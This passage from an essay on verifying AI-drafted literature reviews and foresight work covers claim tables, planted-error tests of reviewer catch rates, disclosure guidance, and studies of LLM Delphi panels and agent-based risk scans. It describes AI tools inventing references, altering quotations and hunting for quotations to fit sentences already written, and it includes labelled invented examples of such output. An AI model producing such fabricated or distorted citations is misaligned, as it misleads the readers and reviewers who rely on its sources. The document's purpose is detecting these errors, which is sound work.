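The Spanish plume database that Al Kalbani and colleagues requested had a similar format, which also made gaps easy to spot. A program could check that every article had a row and no cell was blank, and Codex marked the two articles for which it had no quotation. They also asked for a "claim ledger" at the end of each synthesis, a table that would include the strength of the evidence and remaining uncertainty for every theme.

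A claim table for the invented paragraph on school start times might look like the one below. The tool has supplied the sources and quotations, and the script has searched the full texts.

| Claim in the draft | Source and quotation | Script's result | What a reader would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later starts raise mathematics grades by half a grade | Ostrander and Vell (2021): "a gain of half a grade" | No document to search | The paper doesn't exist |
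| Later starts reduce absence | Halloway (2019): "pupils reported feeling less tired" | Match | The quotation isn't about absence |
| Later starts improve sleep for all pupils | Brandt (2020): "later starts improve sleep for all pupils" | No match | The original has "may" and "some pupils" |
| Teenagers sleep thirty minutes longer | Okafor (2022): "participants slept thirty minutes longer" | Match | The participants were sixty boarders at one school |

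The script catches the invented reference and the altered quotation. It doesn't flag the claim about absence, but a reader can now see the mismatch without opening Halloway's paper. To check the claim about teenagers, a reader still has to open the source, because the quotation doesn't include who the participants were. An AI verifier could check both claims first, leaving the expert to settle any disputes.

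A tool can get a perfect score from the script and still misinterpret its sources. Codex's quotations all passed, yet it classified most passing mentions of the Spanish plume as substantial discussions. A table also contains only the evidence the tool selected. The four studies that found no change in grades would be absent unless the reviewer asked for a column of contradicting evidence, and even then the tool might leave it empty.

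The order of work probably matters too. If the tool writes the synthesis first, it can look for a quotation that seems to fit each finished sentence. This should be less likely if the tool produces the table first, the script is run on it, and the tool then writes only from the rows that passed. Al Kalbani and colleagues didn't compare the two orders, though.

Strict rules about evidence can also make the prose worse. The prompt for the syntheses required a source and page for every claim and forbade guessing, but nothing in it rewarded interpretation. The storm expert who hadn't worked on the published review gave the three syntheses between 3.6 and 3.8 out of 5 for veracity but only 2.3 to 2.5 for insight. The researchers think the prompt was partly to blame, because quoting was the safest way for a tool to comply. A reviewer could apply the strict rules to the table and allow inferences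 in the synthesis, provided that they are labeled and the prompt explains what counts as one.

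## Measuring what a review misses with planted errors

An ordinary review shows which errors the reviewers found, but not how many they missed. Published catch rates come from other teams' reviewers, drafts and time limits, so a team has to test its own panel to learn what it misses. The team can plant known errors in a draft, have the panel review it as usual, and count how many of them the panel finds.

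### Preparing the test

Someone outside the review should prepare the test, based on mistakes the drafting tool makes. Huang and colleagues collected real errors in a pilot study and sorted them by the stage that produced them. Errors in collecting evidence included crediting a finding to the wrong author and omitting accessible contrary evidence. Errors in analysis included distorted numbers and causes inferred from correlations. Errors in generalising included dropping a condition such as "in low-resource settings". A team that has corrected several drafts from the same tool already has a similar collection of errors, and can plant each type about as often as it occurred in those drafts.

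Litvak instead drew up 62 categories of error from existing checklists and sampled evenly across them. He acknowledges that nobody knows how closely his errors match those in real papers.

The easiest way to plant an error is to alter a sentence in the draft. The person preparing the test then only has to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong, which is much quicker than checking an unfamiliar claim. The altered sentence should keep its links and style, because a missing link could reveal the error.

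To plant an omission in the synthesis on school start times, she could remove a paragraph about pupils with afternoon jobs, if it has one, along with its references and any later sentence that mentions it. To test for narrowed attention, she could delete every study from one region or decade. AI models easily caught Litvak's first set of errors, and he found that he needed deletions to make his test hard enough. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

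Reviewers will probably miss deleted material more often than a false statement. But deletions are probably easier to notice than real omissions, because she can delete only what the tool found, and tools tend to find well-known work. For a more realistic test, she can ask a colleague to search independently for studies the original draft left out, then count how many of those the panel notices.

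The test also needs claims known to be correct. Huang and colleagues used narrow, cited claims, and had a language model compare each one with its source and a person check the result. Their design called for one correct claim for every four altered ones. A team that wants a useful estimate of the false alarm rate needs more correct claims than that, and should include some broad ones, because reviewers may accept narrow claims too easily.

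For each planted error, the answer key records the original and altered wording, why the new version is wrong, and what a reviewer must write to get credit. Omissions need the most care, because whoever writes the key has to decide in advance whether, for example, the comment "says little about families" counts as noticing the missing studies of working pupils.

Reviewers should know that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which drafts or how many. Afterwards, the person running the test shows them the answer key and drops any item that turns out to be debatable.

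The safest way to keep planted errors from reaching readers is to plant them in a copy and make all genuine corrections in the original. Before release, someone should search the final text for each altered phrase in the key and confirm that the passages deleted from the copy are present. The test copy should also stay out of shared folders, where a colleague or an AI tool might mistake it for the real draft.

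### A worked example

Suppose two reviewers read a draft of 200 claims with 20 planted errors and together find 12. Their catch rate is 60%, but with only 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%.

They also find nine errors that nobody planted, and the person with the key confirms each one against the sources. If the reviewers catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the draft originally contained

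9 / 0.6 = 15 real errors

and six of them are still there. This is the same reasoning as in the fish estimate, with the planted errors as the marked fish. A catch rate of 78% would imply about 12 real errors and 3 left, while a catch rate of 39% would imply about 23 and 14 left.

Even the range from 3 to 14 is too narrow, because it allows for luck only in finding the planted errors. The reviewers may also have been lucky or unlucky in finding the real ones. Allowing for both gives a range of roughly 1 to 19.

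The results look different when the team separates them by type:

| Type of error | Planted | Planted errors found | Real errors found | Estimated real errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented references and altered quotations | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Unsupported claims | 5 | 4 | 3 | About 1 |
| Overgeneralised findings | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Omissions | 5 | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

The reviewers found 12 of the 15 planted errors in the text (80%) but none of the five omissions. About three real errors remain in the text. For omissions, the formula divides zero by zero, so it gives no estimate.

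Litvak considers a similar calculation for estimating how common each type of error is in real papers. If reviewers catch a tenth of the errors of some type, the papers should contain about ten times as many as the reviewers report. He points out that this fails for types that nobody catches. The overall estimate of six errors left in the example is therefore unreliable for omissions, which the team should report separately.

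### How the estimate can go wrong

The calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones and come in similar proportions. It also assumes that the reviewers worked as they normally do and that all nine unplanted errors they reported are real.

**Planted errors that are too easy or too hard.** If the reviewers catch only 30% of real errors, the nine they found imply a total of 30, so they missed 21 rather than six. If they catch 90%, they missed only one. Catching nearly all the planted errors suggests that those errors were too easy, and catching very few of them while finding many real errors suggests that they were too hard.

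The overlap between the two reviewers' findings can also suggest whether real errors are harder to catch than planted ones. If, of the errors the first reviewer found, the second catches 60% of the planted ones but only 25% of the real ones, the real errors are probably harder. A single draft has too few errors for this comparison, so the team would have to combine results from several drafts. Overlap can't reveal a kind of error that both reviewers always miss.

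A more direct test is to carefully check a random sample of 40 claims that the panel let stand. If 21 errors remained, the sample would contain four or five on average, compared with about one if six remained.

A test with too few planted errors gives an imprecise catch rate. A panel that catches three of five has a catch rate of 60%, but the confidence interval runs from 23% to 88%. The team can see this problem in the wide interval and in scores that jump from one test to the next. Reducing the margin to ten percentage points either way would take about 90 planted errors. That's too many for one draft, but a team could plant a few at a time over a year.

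The usual formula also assumes that items are independent. A tired reviewer or an unfamiliar topic can lead to several misses in the same draft, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the formula's estimate. Huang and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole reports instead of individual claims when calculating their confidence intervals.

Reviewers who expect a test may read more carefully than usual. The planted errors may also keep them alert, since a draft with 15 errors of its own has 35 after 20 are planted. If so, the measured catch rate is closer to the panel's best performance than to its normal performance.

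To detect this, the team can compare how reviewers treat drafts they know contain a test with how they treat other drafts. If reviewers spend 12 minutes per claim on the known tests and seven on the others, or mark far more unaltered text in the known tests, the measured rate doesn't apply to their ordinary work. Testing at random times, without announcing which drafts are tests, should reduce the difference.

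**Uncounted false alarms.** A panel can raise its catch rate just by marking more sentences as wrong. The share of sound claims it rejects shows whether it is doing so.

False alarms also inflate the estimate of how many errors remain. If four of the nine apparent errors were correct statements, the five real ones would imply about eight errors in total and three still unfound, fewer than the team had estimated. Someone therefore has to check each marked statement against the sources before counting it as an error.

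### What to disclose about a review

"Experts reviewed this report" tells readers very little. They need to know who read which parts, how long the reviewers spent, which sources they opened, and what share of errors they catch under those conditions. A statement for the example might read:

> Two education researchers each read the whole draft and spent 15 hours on it. Between them, they checked 90 of the 200 claims against the full text of the cited sources and did not open the sources for the rest. In a test on this draft, they found 12 of 15 planted errors in the text (80%; 95% interval 55–93%) and none of five planted omissions. They wrongly rejected 2 of 20 sound claims. The editors removed all the planted errors and estimate that about three real errors remain in the text, but they cannot estimate the number of omissions.

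The catch rate here is for the whole review, including the decision to leave 110 claims unchecked. If the team halves the reading time, changes the reviewers or switches to another drafting tool, it can't assume that the rate still holds. A team that hasn't tested its panel can still disclose everything else and say that it hasn't measured a catch rate.

### What current guidance requires

The best-known guidance on AI in evidence synthesis is RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), recommendations by more than 30 authors from organisations around the world, according to slides published by the National Academies. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, and three similar organisations endorsed its aims in a joint statement. Under *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), authors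 remain responsible for the whole synthesis, must use AI with human oversight, and must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as whether a study is eligible or how strong the evidence is.

The required details include the tool's name and version, its purpose, its limitations and evidence that it is suitable for the task. Under the statement, authors should also describe "any steps taken to verify AI-generated outputs", wherever possible and practical. The statement includes no request for the number of errors those steps would catch.

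Cochrane's group on rapid reviews, which are syntheses done on a shorter timetable, has stricter rules. Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, require a person to verify all AI outputs and forbid fully automating any step. Review authors must state in advance how they will verify the outputs, then describe the extent of human oversight and any validation in a section called "AI Use Disclosure". A measured catch rate would fit well there, though the group doesn't request one.

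Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight is fallible, citing research showing that up to half of the data items people extract from studies contain errors, depending on the reviewer's experience and the topic. In a review of AI tools, the median rate of incorrect extractions was 14%. The two figures come from different studies and aren't directly comparable, but they are a good reason to measure the human check as well as the tool.

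*Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* (Holst, 2025) proposes a checklist, PRISMA-trAIce, with the most detailed questions about human checking. They cover how many people validated the AI's outputs, whether they worked independently, their qualifications, what proportion they checked, and how they resolved disagreements. The checklist also covers any calibration of the reviewers, which could include a planted-error test, but its items on measuring performance concern the AI tool, not the people checking it.

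The checklist is named after PRISMA, the standard guideline for reporting systematic reviews, but the group that oversees PRISMA doesn't endorse it. Writing for the group in *PRISMA-trAIce*, Moher (2026) explains that the checklist's developers did not follow the group's process for reaching consensus. The letter, published in August 2026, says official PRISMA guidance on AI tools will appear soon. Until then, authors can use the checklist's questions about reviewers without presenting them as a PRISMA requirement.

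Guidance in other fields also tends to use human judgement as the standard. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) recommends validating a model's outputs against human judgement, but notes that comparing several human and AI judges can increase confidence in a finding without proving that any one judge is valid. Planted errors avoid part of this problem because the answers are known in advance.

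A team that measures its catch rate still has to decide whether that rate is high enough. In 2025, Cochrane said there was no consensus on how correct a synthesis should be, even when people do all the work, or on what effect of errors is acceptable. A catch rate of 80% might be enough for a background briefing that readers will check again, but too low for a policy brief that a school district will act on directly.

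## Reviewing foresight work, where the answer is not yet known

A planted-error test depends on an answer key, and nobody can write one for events that haven't happened. Foresight teams in governments, companies and universities explore several possible futures so that people can prepare for them. Suppose such a team asks how the school day might change, and an AI tool returns this passage, which is made up for this illustration:

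> In 2025, a Norwegian school district let pupils choose their own start times (Haugland, 2025). By 2040, most secondary schools will have given up a common timetable.

A reviewer can search for the trial and for Haugland's paper, but she can't look up what schools will do in 2040. Omissions also matter more in foresight work than in a literature review, because the purpose is to notice what is unlikely or what others have overlooked. A list of only the changes everyone expects is of little use, even if they all happen.

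### How the methods work and where models enter

*Horizon scanning* is a search for early signs of change, often called weak signals. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, distinguish exploratory scans, which look for new issues, from issue-centred scans, which look for further signs of a known issue. They describe an exploratory scan that conservation scientists run every year:

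1. About 25 experts independently search papers, reports, websites and conferences over several months.
2. Each expert anonymously submits short summaries of two to five issues.
3. A facilitator circulates all the summaries, and the experts score them anonymously for a combination of novelty, plausibility and potential impact.
4. The facilitator shortlists about twice as many issues as the final list needs. At least two or three people look for evidence for and against each one. They didn't propose it and usually aren't specialists in it.
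5. The group discusses the shortlist at a workshop, still without naming who proposed what. Everyone scores the issues again, and the group publishes the top 15.

Software is mostly used for searching and sorting. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes two tools built for scans of new health technologies. SCANAR runs a long list of queries through Google News and merges the results. AIDOC ranks documents by their similarity to ones an analyst has already marked as relevant, and an experimental version adds a language model's assessment of each document.

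A *Delphi study* collects anonymous judgments from a panel of experts, typically 15 to 20, over several rounds. A facilitator asks open questions, turns the answers into statements for the panel to rate, and reports the results back before the next round. The rounds usually continue until the panel agrees. Language models can write the questions, summarise the answers or replace the panel.

*Scenario work* means describing several futures and asking how a plan would fare in each. A team at OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public sector innovation, began by separating its own activities from the partners it deals with and from outside factors such as elections. Next, it had to explore how these could change and combine into a world the team "didn't expect or choose". By then the team had used about half its time and decided to try AI.

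The *Futures Wheel* is a simple way to generate material for scenarios. Participants put an event in the centre, ask what would happen next, then ask the same question about each answer, usually for three rounds. For example, later school starts might push sports practice into the evening, and clubs that use the same pitches might then have to pay for floodlights.

### What practitioners use and what worries them

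In mid-2025, the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), two-thirds already used AI in their work. Of those users, 69% used it to analyse or group trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% to scan the horizon. The benefit they named most often was saving time (39%), although people who used AI only for basic research tasks worked only about 10 to 15% faster.

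The surveyed users' most common concern was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal output (30%). Others were the difficulty of tracing how a tool had reached its answer (12%) and biased or limited data (10%), including a dependence on English-language, Western and historical material. *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future*, a World Economic Forum article about the survey, adds that this dependence can hide weak signals from other regions. Only 27% of the users said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for this work. The summary of the OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* mentions unclear guidelines as a particular obstacle in the public sector.

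The organisers recruited respondents through their own networks and the Dubai Future Foundation's, so the two-thirds figure may not hold for the whole profession. The answers are also opinions, and nobody counted the errors in these practitioners' AI output.

The white paper suggests using different AI tools in parallel to check results. This may catch an invented trial, but it won't reveal an issue that all the tools leave out.

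### What a reviewer can still check

The evidence for a signal needs the same checks as any other reference or claim. If Haugland's paper doesn't exist, the tool may have invented the trial too. But a real signal may have left little evidence. Wintle and colleagues give the example of a tweet about a Tasmanian devil with a tumour on its face, which could be the first sign of a new threat. A search of scholarly databases would miss such a signal, so the reviewer has to look for the original post, patent or local news report before concluding that the tool made it up.

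The reviewer also can't demand as much evidence as she would in a literature review. Wintle and colleagues cite Schultz's point that horizon scanning fits poorly with evidence-based policy, because it looks for issues that may not yet have definitive evidence behind them. A reviewer who deleted every issue with thin evidence would delete much of what the scan was meant to find. It makes more sense to keep these issues and label their evidence as thin.

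A reviewer can't fact-check the projection but can criticise its reasoning. One district's trial doesn't show what most schools "will" do, so the sentence about 2040 overgeneralises even if it turns out to be right. The reviewer can also ask what would have to change before then. Schools would need different staffing, buses and exam rules, and the team could look for early changes in each as soon as next year. This would turn the prediction into an issue-centred scan.

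Reviewers can't judge a horizon scan well by waiting to see which of its issues occur. Suppose a team lists 20 unlikely issues, each with an independent 5% chance of occurring. On average one will occur, and there is a 36% chance that none will. Another team could get a much better record by listing only things that are nearly certain, but its scan would tell readers little.

### How researchers have checked AI foresight

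Researchers cannot yet compare AI foresight with actual outcomes, so they have checked it in other ways, such as repeating the exercise or asking experts for ratings. Each method covers only part of what a reviewer needs to know.

Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, replaced the human panel with one small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, which played both the facilitator and all the experts. Each simulated expert received a randomly chosen nationality, education and professional background. The researchers wrote the opening questions, and the model then answered, rated statements and generated new questions for five rounds. A filter removed questions too similar to one another. The discussions produced themes such as geopolitical tension, economic inequality and regulation.

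Bertolotti and Mari checked their results by running the study three times with the same settings and looking for similar outcomes. This tests whether the method is repeatable, but a model that overlooks the same things every time would pass easily. They present the study as a demonstration and acknowledge that the model's knowledge stops at a certain date and that varied expertise is hard to achieve.

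Personas are a doubtful substitute for a varied panel because every simulated expert draws on the same model. If the errors of 20 simulated experts were as strongly correlated as those of the models in Spiro's forecasting test, the panel would be equivalent to only 1.3 independent experts under the formula for correlated judges. With a correlation of 0.2, which is more typical of human forecasters, it would be equivalent to about four. These figures are only a rough guide to a discussion meant to produce ideas.

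In the ordinary method, a facilitator can look for the statements on which experts disagree most and ask about those in the next round. The simulated panel also lost this useful feature, because Bertolotti and Mari based new questions on the average answers alone. A statement that everyone rates 3 out of 5 has the same average as one that half the panel rates 1 and the other half rates 5, but only the second needs discussion.

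*Assessment Method for Generative AI Technology in Foresight and Policy Design* asked experts in foresight, AI and policy to appraise an AI assistant for anticipatory governance, which means preparing policy for new technologies before their effects are hard to control. The experts considered it in three cases, on how AI might affect electoral, environmental and labour law. The aim was to learn how far they trusted the assistant and to develop a reusable assessment protocol. Trust is worth studying, but it is a poor measure of quality, because experts may trust a familiar, well-written scenario more than an odd one that deserves attention.

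The study also includes a small demonstration of how wording can drift. The researchers asked ChatGPT twice to describe itself in one sentence. One answer used "vast array" where the other used "diverse", and ChatGPT, when asked, treated these as different concepts. A change like that in a policy scenario could alter its meaning without anyone noticing.

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough check. The researchers wanted to anticipate the wider harms of four technologies: a chatbot companion, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that would match people seeking assisted death with providers. Six GPT-4.1 mini agents, each with a different attitude, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", worked through a Futures Wheel for each technology. The researchers repeated the process 30 times per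 technology, and the average number of distinct risks per run ranged from 27 to 47 across the four.

They also had 42 people with relevant expertise and 42 laypeople fill in Futures Wheels individually, some with optional AI help. Then 170 experts rated the agents' risks, and a separate group of 120 rated the risks from people. Neither group knew where the risks had come from. The experts classed 93% of the agents' risks as systemic, meaning they could affect society widely. The share was much lower for most of the sets from people.

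Part of that difference may come from the instructions. The agents were told to produce systemic consequences, using a definition adapted from EU guidance, and the raters' cards also included a definition. A high score therefore partly shows that the agents can describe a risk in large-scale terms. Seven senior specialists ("domain leaders" in the study) were stricter, classing about 75% of the agents' risks as systemic.

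Their reasons for rejecting the others would be useful to any reviewer. Some risks, such as data breaches, applied to any AI product. Others were unlikely to be caused by the technology, such as the collapse of social cohesion that the agents linked to griefbots. The leaders also rejected risks that were too vague, affected only individuals, or sounded like benefits.

The leaders then added 19 risks that the agents had missed. One leader asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was harming them, and whether a school or the police would hear of it. Another pointed out that griefbots might take over funeral arrangements from families and religious communities. The leaders had already read and ranked the agents' risks, so they might have thought of others if they had started without the list. They also said that the list was broad and included risks they hadn't considered.

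### Measuring the variety of a set of scenarios

Fröhling and colleagues measured variety by sorting risks into six categories: political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal. They then calculated a normalised Shannon index, which can be written as

D = −Σ p ln(p) / ln(6)

Here, p is the share of risks in each category, and the sum covers the categories in use. A list of 18 social risks and two legal ones scores 0.18. An even split between social and legal scores 0.39, and an even spread over all six categories scores 1.

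A higher score isn't always better, since a children's toy may have more social risks than political ones. The index can reveal an empty category, but it stays the same if somebody replaces a routine legal risk with a startling one, so it can't show whether a list contains anything unexpected.

Raters scored novelty separately, on a scale from 1 to 5. The agents' risks averaged between 2.64 for the chatbot and 2.99 for the griefbot, so even their best average was only about the middle of the scale. Most of the averages for people's risks were lower, at 2.3 or less, but different people rated the two sets.

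More worryingly, the distribution of risks over the categories was nearly the same in every run, with an average similarity above 0.95, and runs after about the 20th added no new risks or benefits. Fröhling and colleagues treat this as evidence that the method is reliable. It also means that running the tool again won't do much to help a reviewer find omissions.

The researchers tried GPT-5 and an open model from Meta as well as GPT-4.1 mini, but environmental effects were almost entirely absent from the output of all three. The leaders later raised one such effect, the waste from discarded AI toys.

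People's lists were narrow too. Of the risks they suggested for the chatbot, 86% were social, and none were political or economic. But these participants came from an online recruitment platform and worked alone, whereas a conservation scan involves months of searching, scoring and argument. The study therefore doesn't show that agents would produce a broader list than an established panel.

### Comparing AI scans with expert scans

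Schmidt and colleagues come closer to such a comparison, though only for screening documents. They used records from 12 past horizon scans to test whether AIDOC would rank the analysts' chosen documents near the top. In theory, an analyst could find 95% of those documents while reading about 65% fewer documents overall. But she wouldn't know when she had reached 95%, and adding a rule for when to stop reduced the saving to 20%.

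The missing 5% could matter a lot. AIDOC mainly ranks documents by their similarity to relevant ones the analyst has already found, so the most unusual signals are likely to come last. SCANAR ranks news articles by their position in Google's results, then by how many of the team's queries returned them. An early report of something new may match only one query and appear far down the results.

The test also treats the analysts' past choices as correct. If they overlooked an important document, AIDOC would lose marks for ranking it at the top. To learn whether AI finds signals that experts miss, researchers would need to run two separate scans of the same field, mix the results, and have a new panel score them without knowing which scan produced each one. The most interesting figures would be how many valued issues each scan found that the other missed.

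### What happens when the panel reads an AI draft first

The older methods already protect against narrowed attention, mostly by having people think separately before they see a common list. A team could lose that protection by circulating an AI draft at the start.

| Safeguard | How it helps | If everyone reads an AI draft first |
|---|---|---|
| Independent submission | People search in different places and bring different issues | They all start from the same issues |
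| Anonymous scoring | Nobody has to defer to a senior colleague | Scores are still private, but the draft may have influenced all of them |
| Feedback between rounds | People learn from one another's reasons | Much of the feedback may repeat the draft |
| A varied panel | Different backgrounds expose different gaps | The differences have less chance to appear |

This is an inference from anchoring experiments on other tasks, and none of these foresight studies tested it directly. In Fröhling and colleagues' experiment, experts with optional AI help produced 23 to 32 risks per technology, compared with 7 to 17 without it. The experts with AI help could add its suggestions by pressing a button, so the larger number doesn't show that the AI helped them think of more risks themselves.

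The safeguards still work if the AI's list arrives after the experts have submitted theirs. The facilitator can then add the AI's issues to the pool in the same format, without a label. People who didn't propose an issue already look for evidence for and against it, so they can also check whether the Norwegian trial took place. Wintle and colleagues explain that the conservation scan gives this job to non-specialists because they may have fewer preconceptions, and because the specialists will contribute their knowledge in the discussion anyway.

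Ranking issues by average score can overlook one that a few people rate highly, whoever proposed it. Suppose ten people score two issues out of 10. All of them give the first a 6. Three give the second a 10 and the other seven give it a 3, for an average of 5.1. The first issue ranks higher, although the three people may have seen something that the others missed. The facilitator should therefore bring issues with widely split scores to the workshop as well as those with high averages.

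Publishing what the panel rejected also helps. In a scan of Antarctic research described by Wintle and colleagues, scientists submitted about 1,000 questions online, and 75 representatives reduced them to 80. The organisers put all the submitted questions in a public database, so outsiders could see which ones the representatives had dropped. A team that uses AI could likewise publish the tool's full list of signals.

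### The case for using AI to widen a scan

Human panels also have blind spots. Wintle and colleagues note that scans run by researchers tend to over-represent scholars and that language barriers exclude some people. They expect AI to allow searches free of the individual searcher's biases. Automated scanning is also fast and systematic, and a language model can read local news in languages nobody on the panel speaks.

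This is a good reason to use AI for searching, but it doesn't guarantee wider coverage. The tool can find only sources that are online and accessible, and its ranking may also favour those in English, as the surveyed practitioners feared. A reviewer can check this by listing the language and country of each source, as she would for a literature review. If 90 of 100 signals come from English-language media, the tool's ability to read Norwegian has done little to widen the search.

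Bevolo and Draeger (2024) go further and argue that invented content can itself be useful. They say a model's errors can lead to scenarios that nobody would have foreseen, which people can then check and develop together. They also expect workshop participants to criticise an AI's list more freely than a colleague's, because nobody's feelings or position are at stake. They argue for these claims but do not test them, and Draeger works for Shaping Tomorrow, a foresight company.

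A false statement can probably prompt a good question. Even if the Norwegian trial never happened, the team could usefully ask what would follow if pupils chose their own start times. But a panel may rate the idea as more plausible because it believes a district has already tried it. The reviewer should delete the trial and its reference, and the team can keep the idea as speculation.

Freer criticism would help too, but it mostly concerns the items already on the list. Participants could criticize every risk the agents proposed for the AI toy and still not think of the risk that a child tells it a secret. Bevolo and Draeger suggest that the facilitator also ask what to add to the list.
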